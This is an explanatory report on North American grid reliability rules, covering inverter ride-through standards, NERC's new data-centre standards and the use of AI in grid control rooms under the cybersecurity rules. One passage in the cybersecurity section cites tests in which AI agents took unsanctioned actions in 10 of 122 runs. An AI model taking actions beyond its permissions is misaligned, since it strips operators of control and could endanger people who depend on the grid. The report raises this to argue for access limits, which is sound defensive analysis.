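None of the American events caused a blackout, but a similar failure contributed to one in Great Britain. On August 9, 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London, and within a second the output of Hornsea One, a large offshore wind farm, fell from 799 MW to 62 MW. A gas-fired plant and many small generators also disconnected. The total loss reached about 1,900 MW, but the grid operator had backup for only about 1,000 MW.

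Britain's grid normally runs at 50 hertz. When the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Their power was back within 45 minutes, but some rail passengers were stuck for hours because software prevented drivers from restarting the trains.

The lightning caused only a brief dip in voltage at Hornsea, but the turbines' control system reacted with growing oscillations in reactive power until protection disconnected the turbines. The wind farm was producing nearly 800 MW even though it was still under construction and held an interim operational notification, meaning it had not yet been shown to meet all the requirements. Staged permission limits risk only if the early stages also limit how much generation the grid can lose.

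Hornsea's owner already had an update to the control software and installed it by the next day. The company later paid £4.5 million into a fund run for the energy regulator. A government inquiry recommended a review of how the grid operator tests and models new and modified plants, particularly those with complex control systems.

### Requiring performance instead of settings

NERC responded to the American events with alerts and then with new standards. In June 2024 it issued an alert on the quality of inverter models. In May 2025 it issued a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. NERC's board must approve the "essential actions" in a Level 3 alert, and companies must report back on them, as Mali and Davis (2026) explain in *Reliability Compliance Update*. An alert is quicker to issue than a standard, but it doesn't carry a standard's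 penalties.

The main new standard is PRC-029-1. The older rule mostly limited the settings of a plant's protection, so a plant could comply and still drop out during a fault for some other reason. PRC-029-1 requires the plant to stay connected and keep operating, whatever the settings. Its main requirements appear in FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the order that approved it:

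- The plant must ride through voltage disturbances of specified depths and durations, including up to four voltage deviations within ten seconds.
- It must ride through specified frequency disturbances while the frequency changes by up to 5 hertz per second. That is more than six times the rate in the earlier example of a network that lost a tenth of its generation.
- The standard restricts momentary cessation and requires the plant to return to its earlier output after the disturbance.

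Plant owners resisted the draft. NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered* records that the draft failed three ballots and that NERC's board used its special power to move it forward in August 2024. After a technical conference that September, NERC kept the requirements close to IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary engineering standard, and dropped the idea of stricter ones. It also expanded the exemptions for older plants to cover frequency as well as voltage.

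An owner can get an exemption only for a plant that is in service by the standard's effective date, and only from the requirements that the plant's hardware can't meet. The exemption lasts until the owner replaces the hardware. Ørsted, which builds wind farms, asked FERC to reject the standard because it could delay projects or lead to their cancellation. Louisiana's utility regulator worried that the exemptions could undermine reliability. FERC approved the standard in July 2025 and told NERC to report on the effect of the exemptions 18 months after the period for requesting them ends. Owners can submit requests until October 1, 2027, so the report is due in about April 2029.

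The standard took effect for plants above 75 MVA on October 1, 2026. Plants above 20 MVA follow on January 1, 2027, according to IEEE PES's *Inverter Based Resources Standards in Electric Power Grids* (2026). ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) says NERC has issued guidance on when its auditors may show leniency, because there are too few qualified manufacturers and vendors for every owner to finish the design work on time. Large plants that were running before April 2025 need to prove their performance in operation only as the necessary recording equipment becomes available.

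A revision, PRC-029-2, would add a narrow exception for some wind farms that send power through high-voltage direct-current links. During a fault, these links burn off surplus energy as heat, and repeated faults can overheat the equipment. Under the draft that Mali and Davis describe, the equipment must be able to absorb the link's full rated power for at least two seconds, and the owner must agree on operating measures with the local grid companies. The revision passed its final ballot on August 7, 2026. Trade groups had worried that some owners would be in violation while waiting for the revision. FERC declined to intervene and left the problem to NERC, according to ESIG's *January 27 2026 Meeting Recap* (2026).

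### Checking the model against the plant

NERC has also tightened its rules for the models, because better performance rules do not make the models accurate. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved separate definitions of verification and validation. Verification uses documents about the plant's design and settings to confirm that the model has the right structure and values. Validation compares simulation results with measurements of what actually happened.

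For the solar farm, verification might show that the trip setting in the model matches the one in the inverters. Validation might replay a recorded fault and compare the model's output with the plant's. A model can pass the first check and fail the second if it leaves out a protective function that the real inverters have. Every number in the model may then be correct and the prediction still wrong, much as happened at Odessa.

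The order also requires planning coordinators to compare their models of the whole system with its actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. Owners of inverter-based plants must supply EMT models, except for older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, objected that this exclusion shifted the burden to planners, who have neither knowledge of the equipment nor access to it.

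NERC replied that without the manufacturer's help, an owner would have to stress the plant deliberately to learn how it behaves, which could endanger the grid. Planners could use a generic model instead. FERC sided with NERC, partly because owners must document that the manufacturer's support has ended. The compromise is understandable, but a generic model is least useful for finding behaviour peculiar to one manufacturer's code, which caused much of the original trouble.

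NERC is also updating its advice on commissioning and took comments on a draft non-binding guideline from June 18 to July 18, 2026. The draft covers eight topics, including checks of the plant as built, monitoring after commissioning, periodic tests, and how complex plant controls can fail. A new recommended practice, IEEE 2800.2-2026, explains how to test and verify inverter-based plants. Neither document gives engineers a way to reproduce a major fault at a working plant, but checks of the finished plant should catch the simpler problem of an installer loading settings that differ from those in the study.

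### Which changes need a new study?

NERC's standard on interconnection studies, FAC-002, applies to existing plants as well as new ones. If an owner wants to make a "qualified change" to a plant, planners must study its effect on reliability. Each planning coordinator publishes its own definition of the term. Adding capacity would probably count. Replacing the inverters or changing their control settings may also count, depending on the coordinator.

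Earlier versions of FAC-002 used the phrase "materially modifying" for changes to a plant, and NERC replaced it because people confused it with a similar phrase in FERC's rules. Under those rules, a "material modification" is a change that would affect the cost or timing of other applicants' projects. New inverter software might have no effect on other applicants but still change how the plant behaves during a fault.

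FAC-002 is therefore more flexible than the rule for remedial action schemes, which has one list for the whole continent. A coordinator can define the changes that require a new study to include settings and software, but under a narrow definition a manufacturer could update thousands of inverters without one. Coordinators may soon have to rewrite their definitions because NERC asked them, in a 2026 alert, to account for large computing sites.

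Requiring a full study for every software update would also create dangers. The update at Hornsea removed a serious flaw within a day. If the owner had needed a 150-day study first, it would have had to choose between leaving the faulty version in service and shutting down one of the largest wind farms in the world.

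## How are rules made when a new kind of actor appears?

Data centres, like power plants, run software that can disturb the grid. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and its backup system can disconnect it from the grid in a fraction of a second. NERC had no standards for data centres when companies began building them at this scale, so they are a good test of how quickly NERC can extend its rules to a new kind of actor.

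### Two sudden losses

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a surge arrester, which protects equipment from lightning, failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line correctly. Automatic controls then reconnected it several times in case the fault had cleared, but it had not. In its incident review, NERC counted six faults in 82 seconds.

Each fault briefly pulled down the voltage at nearby data centres. Their backup supplies can carry the servers through a short dip, but at many sites, three dips within a minute trigger a switch to the site's own batteries and generators. The site then stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once.

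Losing customers has the opposite effect to losing a power plant. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, which was harmless, and nobody lost power involuntarily. But the local voltage rose to about 7 percent above normal, so operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage.

Everything except the arrester worked as designed. Reclosing often restores a line within seconds of a lightning strike, and three dips in a minute are a reasonable sign of a bad supply. The problem came from combining the two, and from dozens of sites using similar logic. Grid operators had not expected the loss.

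Two years later, on July 22, 2026, data centres in the same region cut their demand by a larger amount, about 3,800 MW, after another fault that relays had cleared properly, according to Meier (2026) in *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation for the Texas grid operator. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator.

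### From incident to standard

NERC calls data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites "computational loads". The table shows how it came to write standards for them. Several of the dates come from *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the order in which FERC told NERC to finish the standards.

| Date | Step | Time since the first loss |
|---|---|---|
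| July 10, 2024 | Data centres in Virginia drop about 1,500 MW | |
| January 8, 2025 | NERC publishes its incident review | 6 months |
| September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert, which contains recommendations | 14 months |
| March 18, 2026 | NERC's Standards Committee authorises work on a standard | 20 months |
| April 1, 2026 | NERC proposes to register sites of 20 MW or more | 21 months |
| May 4, 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert | 22 months |
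| July 16, 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards by December 31 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | The standards pass their final ballot | 27 months |
| November 2026 | NERC files its proposal with FERC | 28 months |
| First quarter of 2027 | Expected FERC approval | 30 to 33 months |

Patel reported the vote in *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026) and the November filing in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). Texas RE estimated the approval date, and FERC could still send the standards back.

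Section 215 covers users of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators, so NERC could regulate data centres without a new law. But it had to add a category to its register, because its standards apply only to the kinds of company listed there.

In March, NERC told FERC that it would file the first standards by the end of 2026. FERC agreed with the plan but wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines", so its order made NERC's target a legal deadline. FERC also told NERC to submit a plan for a second set of standards by March 1, 2027. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) explains that the order itself placed no immediate duties on data centres.

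### Which data centres count?

NERC's first proposal covered sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV or more and contain more than 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The size and voltage thresholds were almost the same as those for solar, wind and battery plants. In August, after a round of comments, NERC (2026) announced that it had raised these thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kV and split the new category in two, so that a site's owner and its operator would each have duties.

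The change leaves out both a 40 MW data centre on a 115 kV line and a 100 MW one on a 69 kV line. Reuters reported that about 60 data centres dropped off the grid in July 2024, which works out at an average of 25 MW each. The average site would have met the first size threshold but not the second.

That comparison probably overstates the gap, because a "site" can include several buildings and have more than one grid connection. Four neighbouring 25 MW buildings could count as a single 100 MW site if they form a campus under one owner. With four owners, they might not count at all, although a single fault could disconnect all of them.

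NERC had recently lowered its thresholds for solar, wind and battery plants because many small ones could fail together. There are still reasons to start with larger data centres. Fewer companies would have to register, new sites are often far bigger than 50 MW, and a local utility can set its own conditions for smaller ones. But many small sites using the same backup logic would still be a danger.

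Regional operators are setting their own thresholds. MISO, the Midwestern operator, proposes to define a large load as one above 50 MW (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). A large load with at least 25 MW of computing equipment would also be a computational load, so MISO could apply some requirements only to data centres.

### What the standards require

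The drafting team started with existing rules. Meier describes a strategy of reusing the wording of standards for power plants and grid companies, and changing it only where data centres needed something different. The August drafts contained three new standards:

- **CLO-001** covers connection and modelling. Planners must study each new site and each "qualified change" to an existing one, using the same three kinds of simulation as for a power plant. The owner must supply data on when the site will disconnect, what it can ride through and how it will return to normal demand.
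- **CLO-002** covers communication. Grid operators can specify the data they need from a site in real time, and the site must obey their operating instructions. Its staff need initial training in giving and receiving instructions by voice.
- **CLO-003** covers recorders and protection. Owners must install devices that capture what happens during a fault, and must have a process for setting their protection equipment.

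CLO-001 also requires owners to disclose how much of the site is computing equipment and what they expect to use it for. The use matters because a site that trains AI models may have thousands of processors starting and stopping together, which makes its demand swing, while a site that answers users' questions may be steadier. Owners must update the data at least every 13 months, after commissioning, and after a qualified change.

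Suppose the imaginary city with three import lines gets a new 300 MW data centre. Under CLO-001, its owner would have to disclose that the backup system disconnects the data centre from the grid after three voltage dips in a minute. The planner could then simulate six faults in quick succession and see how losing 300 MW would affect the local voltage. If several nearby data centres had the same setting, the planner could see that too.

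However, the new standards don't require a data centre to change the setting. They contain no ride-through requirement, even though failure to ride through a fault caused both losses in Virginia. The drafting team left technical limits for later because those limits were still developing and might differ between regions. It wanted rules that could be ready in 2026.

NERC's working group on large loads has prepared a request for a second standard that would set minimum performance during voltage and frequency disturbances and specify how quickly a site must return to its earlier demand. The working group recommends adapting Texas's voltage requirement for nationwide use. The request also allows different treatment for sites that are already operating or have signed a connection agreement. That may be unavoidable, but the solar plants show that exemptions can leave the original problem in place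 for a long time.

The working group has planned two further requests. One would require data centres to report unexpected disconnections, find the causes and correct them. The other would require planners to study the simultaneous loss of many sites. Until such a standard exists, planners can meet the rules by studying each new data centre individually.

### What alerts and guidelines did in the meantime

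NERC began with alerts, as it had for solar plants. In a Level 2 alert in September 2025, it made recommendations and asked companies what they were doing about large loads. According to NERC's August announcement, the answers later supported its case for registering data centres.

The Level 3 alert of May 2026 went further. Climate Solutions Law counts it as the third such alert in NERC's 58-year history. Its seven essential actions included setting modelling requirements for data centres, studying their effects, creating a commissioning process and installing fault recorders. ReliabilityFirst explained that large loads had dropped off or oscillated within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

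NERC could direct these actions only at companies already on its register, which did not include data centres. NERC (2026) acknowledged this in a paper on the draft alert and described the alert as an interim measure while standards were being developed. It therefore asked utilities and planners to act, and relied on them to impose conditions on data centres through connection agreements. The alert also applied to companies that had no data centres yet but could expect one in the next two years, because NERC (2026) wanted them to be ready before the first application arrived.

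That month NERC also published a voluntary guideline for equipment manufacturers as well as utilities and grid operators. Its advice ranged from connection studies to restoring power after a blackout.

These measures did not prevent the 3,800 MW loss in July 2026. The Level 3 alert was only 11 weeks old, too recent for companies to have installed recorders and revised connection agreements across a region, so the loss is not a fair test of it. The Level 2 alert had been out for ten months, but even a utility that followed every recommendation in it might have had no power to make an existing customer change its backup settings.

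Alerts help identify who is exposed and get simple work started, but they are much less useful when the company that has to change its equipment is not on the register.

### How long did it take?

If FERC approves the standards on the expected schedule, it will do so 30 to 33 months after the first loss. The enforceable duties will start later, on dates set in NERC's implementation plans. Meier advised companies in Texas to prepare for the first of them in 2027.

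Most of the delay in setting the standards came before anyone started drafting. NERC took 20 months after the incident to authorise work on a standard, then only about seven months to get the standards through their final ballot. The second stage was fast partly because the standards borrowed old text and left out ride-through, and partly because the comment period was 30 days instead of the usual 45.

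The wait for a ride-through rule will be longer. Texas RE expects drafting in 2027. If NERC started at the beginning of that year and moved as fast as it did in 2026, FERC might approve the rule in early 2028, about three and a half years after the first loss. The solar ride-through standard took effect for large plants in October 2026, ten years after the Blue Cut fire.

A regional grid operator doesn't always have to wait for NERC; it can propose its own conditions for companies that connect to its network, and FERC can approve them. In August 2026, PJM was considering its own ride-through requirements, and it sent FERC a proposal on computational loads in November. Texas already had rules that NERC's working group could use as a starting point. Regional rules let one region try a requirement before the rest of the continent adopts it, although a manufacturer may then face several versions.

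### Is industry self-regulation the problem?

*Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) argues that the NERC model suits an older electricity industry. When regulated monopolies ran nearly all of the industry, the people who understood the grid also had good reasons to keep it reliable. A monopoly could usually charge its customers for new equipment, and it had no competitors to hinder.

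Those conditions have weakened. In much of the country, power plants now compete, and a reliability rule can determine which are profitable. Companies that vote on a standard may also own older plants that would benefit if wind or solar plants faced higher costs. The newer technologies also require different expertise. Macey and colleagues therefore want more direct government oversight of reliability.

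The ride-through standard for solar and wind plants, which failed three ballots, supports their concern in one respect. The industry had a formal way to delay a rule that would cost its members money, whether the objections came from self-interest or from real limits in the hardware.

Most of the companies voting on the new standards will not have to follow the rules for data-centre owners. They may approve burdens they would have resisted for themselves, which could be one reason the ballots moved quickly. Data-centre companies can join NERC's voting body as large customers, but that is only one of its ten segments. But NERC raised the thresholds after receiving comments, so the newcomers and their allies had some influence.

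First and Faugust, the two FERC lawyers, review the model's first 20 years more favourably. Their best argument is that FERC can order a standard on a specific matter. The industry can shape the wording, but it cannot keep a subject off the agenda once FERC has ordered a standard on it. FERC can therefore draw on the engineers who run the equipment every day without having to accept their judgement about whether a problem deserves a rule.

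The 2026 order fits this account well. FERC set a deadline and did not have to design a data-centre standard itself. NERC met the deadline with more than a month to spare. The results of the past 20 years are harder to interpret. North America has not had a cascading blackout on the scale of 2003 since the standards became mandatory, but blackouts of that size were already rare, and other things changed over the same period.

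FERC's power is less useful when it acts late, though. It issued its order 18 months after NERC published its incident review in January 2025, although nothing in section 215 prevented it from acting sooner. A government regulator in NERC's place would probably have helped with the solar standard, because the industry would have had no vote. It would not necessarily have produced a data-centre standard sooner, because FERC, itself a government agency, was also slow to act.

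The case for more government control is therefore strongest when companies oppose a rule that would bind them, and weaker when nobody has yet noticed a new source of danger or taken it seriously. In the second case, regulators need prompt incident reports and someone with a duty to act on them.

### Reforming the process

NERC has its own proposal for moving faster. In February 2025, its board set up a task force to review how NERC starts, drafts and votes on standards. Shockley's *Rebuilding the Runway While the Planes Are Still Landing* describes the resulting plan as a rebuild that changes who writes the rules as well as how quickly they can take effect. The plan would abolish the Standards Committee, the industry body that authorises new projects.

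The changes went out for comment on August 26, 2026. Anyone could comment on the revised rules of procedure, but only members of NERC's voting body, their proxies and registered contributors could comment on the detailed manual for writing standards, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026). Members voted on the manual from October 16 to 26. For the reform to take effect, NERC's board and FERC must also approve the changes to NERC's rules.

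The vote shows that under self-regulation, regulated companies help decide how quickly a regulator can bind them, a limit that Macey and colleagues would recognise. The vote also comes at an awkward time for data centres. Meier warned that the planned end of the Standards Committee made it uncertain how the next requests, on incident reports and simultaneous losses, would start.

A faster ballot would have saved little time in this case, because the standards took only seven months to draft and approve. A rule requiring NERC to decide within, say, six months of an incident whether a standard was needed could have saved more than a year. Even a decision not to act would then be public, and FERC could overrule it.

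### Could AI have its own NERC?

Some writers have proposed the institution itself as a model for AI, including Covino in a 2024 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. Under a direct copy of it, AI companies and other affected groups would draft technical rules, and a government agency would approve them, send them back or order new ones. The companies know much more about their systems than most officials do, and such a body could revise a technical rule more often than a legislature could.

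Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a looser system in which a government would authorise private bodies to certify the developers of the most capable AI models. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that earned a certificate would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The government would oversee the private bodies and could withdraw their authority.

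Both proposals rely on private expertise under public supervision, but they give companies different reasons to comply. A utility cannot leave NERC's register just because it dislikes a standard, and it can be fined for breaking one. Under Ball's scheme, a developer could decline to join and accept the legal risk. The incentive to join would depend on how often courts held developers responsible for misuse. If they seldom did, protection from lawsuits would be worth little, and careless developers in particular would have little reason to seek a certificate.

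Having several private bodies could also let developers choose the most lenient one. Ball proposes government oversight to address this, since a body that lost its authority could no longer offer anything of value. The grid's history suggests this oversight would need to be close, since the West's narrower definition of remedial action schemes went uncorrected until after the 2011 blackout.

California lawmakers considered a similar idea in 2025. Senate Bill 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury and property-damage cases. The legislature did not pass it that year, but did pass Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. That law creates no private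 certifier. Incident reports may still be a useful first step, since NERC's work on data centres began with an incident report.

### What made NERC possible

The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, but NERC's standards did not become mandatory until 2007. During those 39 years, engineers agreed on measurable requirements such as the N-1 rule and learned how to test whether a utility met them. Congress could therefore make compliance mandatory without waiting for someone to develop the requirements.

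People writing rules for AI have much less existing work to build on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and the leading developers have written their own safety frameworks. These mostly describe how a company should identify and manage risks. None of them includes a calculation that an outside engineer could use, like the one used to set the imaginary city's import limit at 800 MW.

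AI regulation need not begin with 39 years of voluntary standards, as the grid's did. The grid's voluntary period ended after the 2003 blackout, which is a reason not to wait. NERC also drafted its first data-centre standards in months by adapting rules for power plants. An AI agent that sends orders to power plants could likewise inherit many of the grid's existing limits. A general-purpose chatbot could not, because no similar body of rules covers everything its users might ask.

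Utilities also share a physical risk. A company in Ohio that fails to trim the trees near its power lines can black out New York, so each utility has a selfish reason to want its neighbours inspected. AI developers have a weaker version of this interest. A serious accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure might send that company's customers to a competitor. The people harmed may also be outside the industry.

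The shared interest would be stronger among the companies that use AI agents on the grid. If one utility's agent disconnected the wrong plant, neighbouring utilities would feel the effect within seconds. A body of those companies would resemble NERC more than a body of AI developers would, although it would still need information that only the developers have.

The last condition is a government agency with enough power to make the arrangement work. No US agency has authority over AI comparable to FERC's over grid reliability. Under Ball's proposal, the government could withdraw a private body's authority, but that would be a drastic response to a single missing rule. If an AI body's members preferred not to discuss some danger, someone outside it would need the power to put the subject on the agenda and set a deadline.

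## What may AI do in grid control rooms today?

No NERC standard is written specifically for AI tools in control rooms, so grid operators and utilities decide which tools to use, within rules written for other software. The uses they have made public are mostly forecasting and equipment inspection. Tools that advise operators are mostly still in research or trials, and there is very little public evidence of AI models controlling the high-voltage grid directly.

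### Forecasts

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that the Texas grid operator has built. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, as well as the next day and week. The tools average predictions from seven models, and a neural network adds another forecast for some extreme weather. Great Britain's grid operator has worked with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit, on machine-learning forecasts of solar output over the next few hours.

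A wrong forecast can cause trouble even though it doesn't operate any equipment. The imaginary city with three import lines needs 900 MW but may import only 800 MW. If the forecast puts demand at 800 MW, the operator may leave the local power plant off. If the plant takes four hours to start, the operator will discover the mistake too late and have to cut off customers or break the N-1 rule.

Forecasting models also get worse when conditions change. The regional operator PJM saw its average weekday peak demand fall by 10.4 percent between March and May 2020 because of pandemic restrictions. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain why models need constant monitoring. It adds that when a model's performance declines gradually, it is hard to know when to retrain it or switch to a backup.

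A team of volunteers built a model to predict PJM's power exchanges with neighbouring grids, and it performed very well on some of the connections. But nobody had the job of maintaining it, so PJM ended the project before the model went into use.

Outside the control room, utilities use AI to inspect their equipment. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the Texas regional entity, lists drones that photograph transmission lines for software to examine, and satellite images that show where trees are growing too close to the lines. Overgrown trees helped start the 2003 blackout, so spotting them may be one of the more valuable uses of AI.

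### Advice to operators

PJM has studied AI advice on which customers to disconnect, one of an operator's hardest decisions. During a severe windstorm in 2022, it ordered American Electric Power to disconnect customers before a further failure could start a cascade. PJM's usual tools are designed for one contingency that overloads one piece of equipment. In the storm, operators faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies to guard against and several overloads to relieve.

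PJM's researchers then developed a method that calculates the smallest cut in demand that would relieve all the overloads together. It uses machine learning to suggest alternative sets of local circuits to disconnect. The tests succeeded, but after an internal discussion PJM's staff suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

In another project, PJM tried to automate reading outage tickets, the notices that utilities send when they take equipment out of service. Some tickets show that new equipment is about to be switched on, and staff can miss them. The best model balanced false alarms and missed cases reasonably well, but each company's tickets needed different preparation. PJM decided to leave the task to people.

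A chatbot that searches PJM's manuals did better. After several months of trials, Walter and colleagues judged it imperfect but potentially very useful to staff. MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator would also test a generative AI program, Genie, on outage reports.

AI advice during emergencies is further off. ERCOT lists it only as a potential use of language models, which might read measurements from across the grid and recommend load shedding. ISON (2024), an international network of system operators, said its members were still scoping research on decision support. European grid operators are taking part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on AI assistance for people who run power, rail and air traffic networks.

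The US Department of Energy is paying for more such tools through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reported that the money would support grid operations, interconnection studies and real-time help for operators. The funding shows where development is heading, but it isn't evidence of what any control room relies on now.

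Accuracy figures can make a model's advice look safer than it is. Dziho built a small teaching example in which a model predicts whether points on a local network are at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right about 38 of 45 points, or 84 percent. But it missed five of the 21 points that were at risk, nearly a quarter, and an operator who checked only the points it flagged would have overlooked them.

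### Direct control

Engineers call control "closed-loop" when a system measures, decides and acts without waiting for a person. Governors and automatic generation control already do this with fixed formulas. Learned models that do this on a transmission grid are much harder to find.

The best-known attempt is Grid Mind, which a US research arm of State Grid, China's largest grid company, developed in the late 2010s. Its engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and gets a reward for good results, in this case for keeping voltages within their limits. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province. It exchanged data with the centre's main software every five minutes and could calculate a response in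 less than a second.

The published evidence came from numerical studies that used snapshots of the real grid, so it doesn't prove autonomous control, even though the location makes it sound that way. Such studies can show that the chosen actions would have corrected the voltages in the engineers' model, but not how the grid would have behaved over months under the agent's control or how often an operator would have had to step in.

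Later work on such agents has mostly stayed in simulation, including public competitions run by RTE, the French grid operator. None of the uses that ERCOT, PJM or Dziho describe gives a learned model direct control of the high-voltage network.

AI has more freedom at the edge of the grid. Tesla describes its Autobidder software as a real-time trading and control platform for batteries. The software can set when a battery offers power and at what price, but the grid operator's dispatch program selects which offers to accept. A bad bid will usually cost the owner money before it endangers the grid, because the dispatch program still applies line limits. That protection is weaker if hundreds of batteries use the same software and it makes the same error for all of them on the same afternoon.

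A well-documented example of closed-loop control comes from data centres, where in 2018 Google let an AI system adjust the cooling. Every five minutes the system chose settings expected to save energy within safety limits, and a separate local control system checked them before applying them. Staff could take back control at any time. A grid can collapse in seconds, so it leaves less time to correct a mistake than a data centre that warms up slowly.

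### Who knows what is in use?

Companies don't have to announce every AI tool they adopt, so public documents may miss some. On September 17, 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to submit a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Its concerns included made-up answers, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", or failure when conditions change.

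The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Read literally, that could include the dispatch software that has chosen power plants' outputs for decades. A broad definition makes sense for an inventory, since a utility can't leave out a tool by calling it something else, but it would be a poor basis for a licence because chatbots and dispatch programs need different tests.

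The inventory covers utilities, so it will still leave out the separate organisation that runs New York's high-voltage grid and market.

### NERC's position on who decides

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. It distinguishes several modes of operation, including active control, in which the AI acts on the grid, and co-pilot, in which the AI helps an operator who makes the decisions. NERC's position is that the operator has the final say, whatever the tool recommends.

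The paper is advisory, so companies don't have to follow it. It covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task such as predicting demand. It doesn't cover agents built on general-purpose language models, although such an agent could combine several of the tasks that NERC considers separately. It might forecast a shortage, choose a response and write the order to a power plant.

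In a March 2026 presentation, Dziho similarly described AI as a tool, not a replacement for engineers or operators. Dziho recommended that humans review AI recommendations and advised companies to fit AI into NERC's existing rules.

Those rules were not written for AI, but they already restrict its direct control of the grid. A remedial action scheme needs approval even if it runs on an AI model, and a certified system operator must be an individual. The rules are much less clear about a tool that in practice makes the decisions for a certified operator who is still on duty.

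### How do the cybersecurity rules treat AI?

NERC's cybersecurity rules, the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards, apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the bulk power system within 15 minutes. They don't cover a tool that calculates next year's maintenance budget, but they could cover one that recommends which customers to disconnect in an emergency. Even if an operator sends the order, bad advice could cause harm within that time.

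A utility must classify these systems as high, medium or low impact, and the stricter rules apply only to high- and medium-impact systems. The rules also cover certain equipment at local distribution companies. NERC's *CIP-010-5* (2024), a draft of a future standard, covers systems that can automatically shed 300 MW or more of load under common control. Putting an AI model in charge of such a system would not exempt the system from the rules.

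FERC (2026) published a staff report in October on the lessons of that year's cybersecurity audits. The auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. Brager (2026), in *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, notes that the report's examples were ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies generally controlled the tools' access, but in different ways, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026).

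The auditors relied on CIP-004, a standard that requires companies to authorise access to protected systems and information, and to remove that access when it is no longer needed. An employee who connects an AI assistant to a protected folder may give it the same access as the employee to information about the grid's weak points. If the assistant can also send commands, a mistake could affect equipment.

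Some evidence suggests that agents go beyond their instructions when they are able to. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. These were cybersecurity exercises, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent that schedules power plants would behave. But a utility would be unwise to rely on instructing an agent not to send orders when it could withhold the permission to send them.

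The same audits found another gap that did not involve AI but matters for it. In two cases, a parent company or contractor controlled several companies' power plants from one control centre. Each plant operator had classed its own systems as low impact, and nobody had counted them together. A control centre reaches medium impact when it controls 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection. If ten companies each hired the same AI service to run a 200 MW plant, each might class its own system as low impact while the service controlled 2,000 MW.

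### When a supplier updates the model

The CIP-010 standard covers changes to protected systems. It requires a company to keep a baseline, a record of how each high- or medium-impact system is configured. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, installed software, custom programs, open network ports and security patches.

The company must authorise any change that departs from the baseline, check that it won't weaken security and update the record within 30 days. For high-impact systems, the company must generally test the change first. For certain software changes, it must also verify who supplied the software and check that nobody has tampered with it, as Ferris (2025) explains in *CIP-010-4 R1*.

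Whether these steps apply to a new AI model depends largely on where the model runs.

| Change | Does it depart from the CIP-010 baseline? |
|---|---|
| The utility installs a new version of an AI program on its own protected server | Yes, because the software version changes |
| A supplier replaces the model behind an online service | Not necessarily, because nothing on the utility's server may change |
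| Someone rewrites the standing instructions given to the model | Not necessarily, although the advice may change |
| An administrator lets a tool send orders as well as read data | Not necessarily, although the rules on access may apply |

Brager warns that a supplier's update can change a tool's behaviour without altering any item in the baseline. Suppose an online tool used to recommend cutting imports to 800 MW before the evening peak but, after an update, recommends the cut only once a line is overloaded. The utility's records could still be correct, showing the same product name, the same open ports and no new software. The operator might notice only that the tool was making fewer recommendations.

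Limits on cloud computing reduce this danger for the systems that run the grid directly. ERCOT reports that complying with the CIP standards restricts its use of the cloud, and that NERC may need to revise some definitions to accommodate cloud services. A model on a utility's own server changes only when someone installs the change. If NERC makes cloud services easier to use without adding a rule on model updates, it will remove some of this accidental protection.

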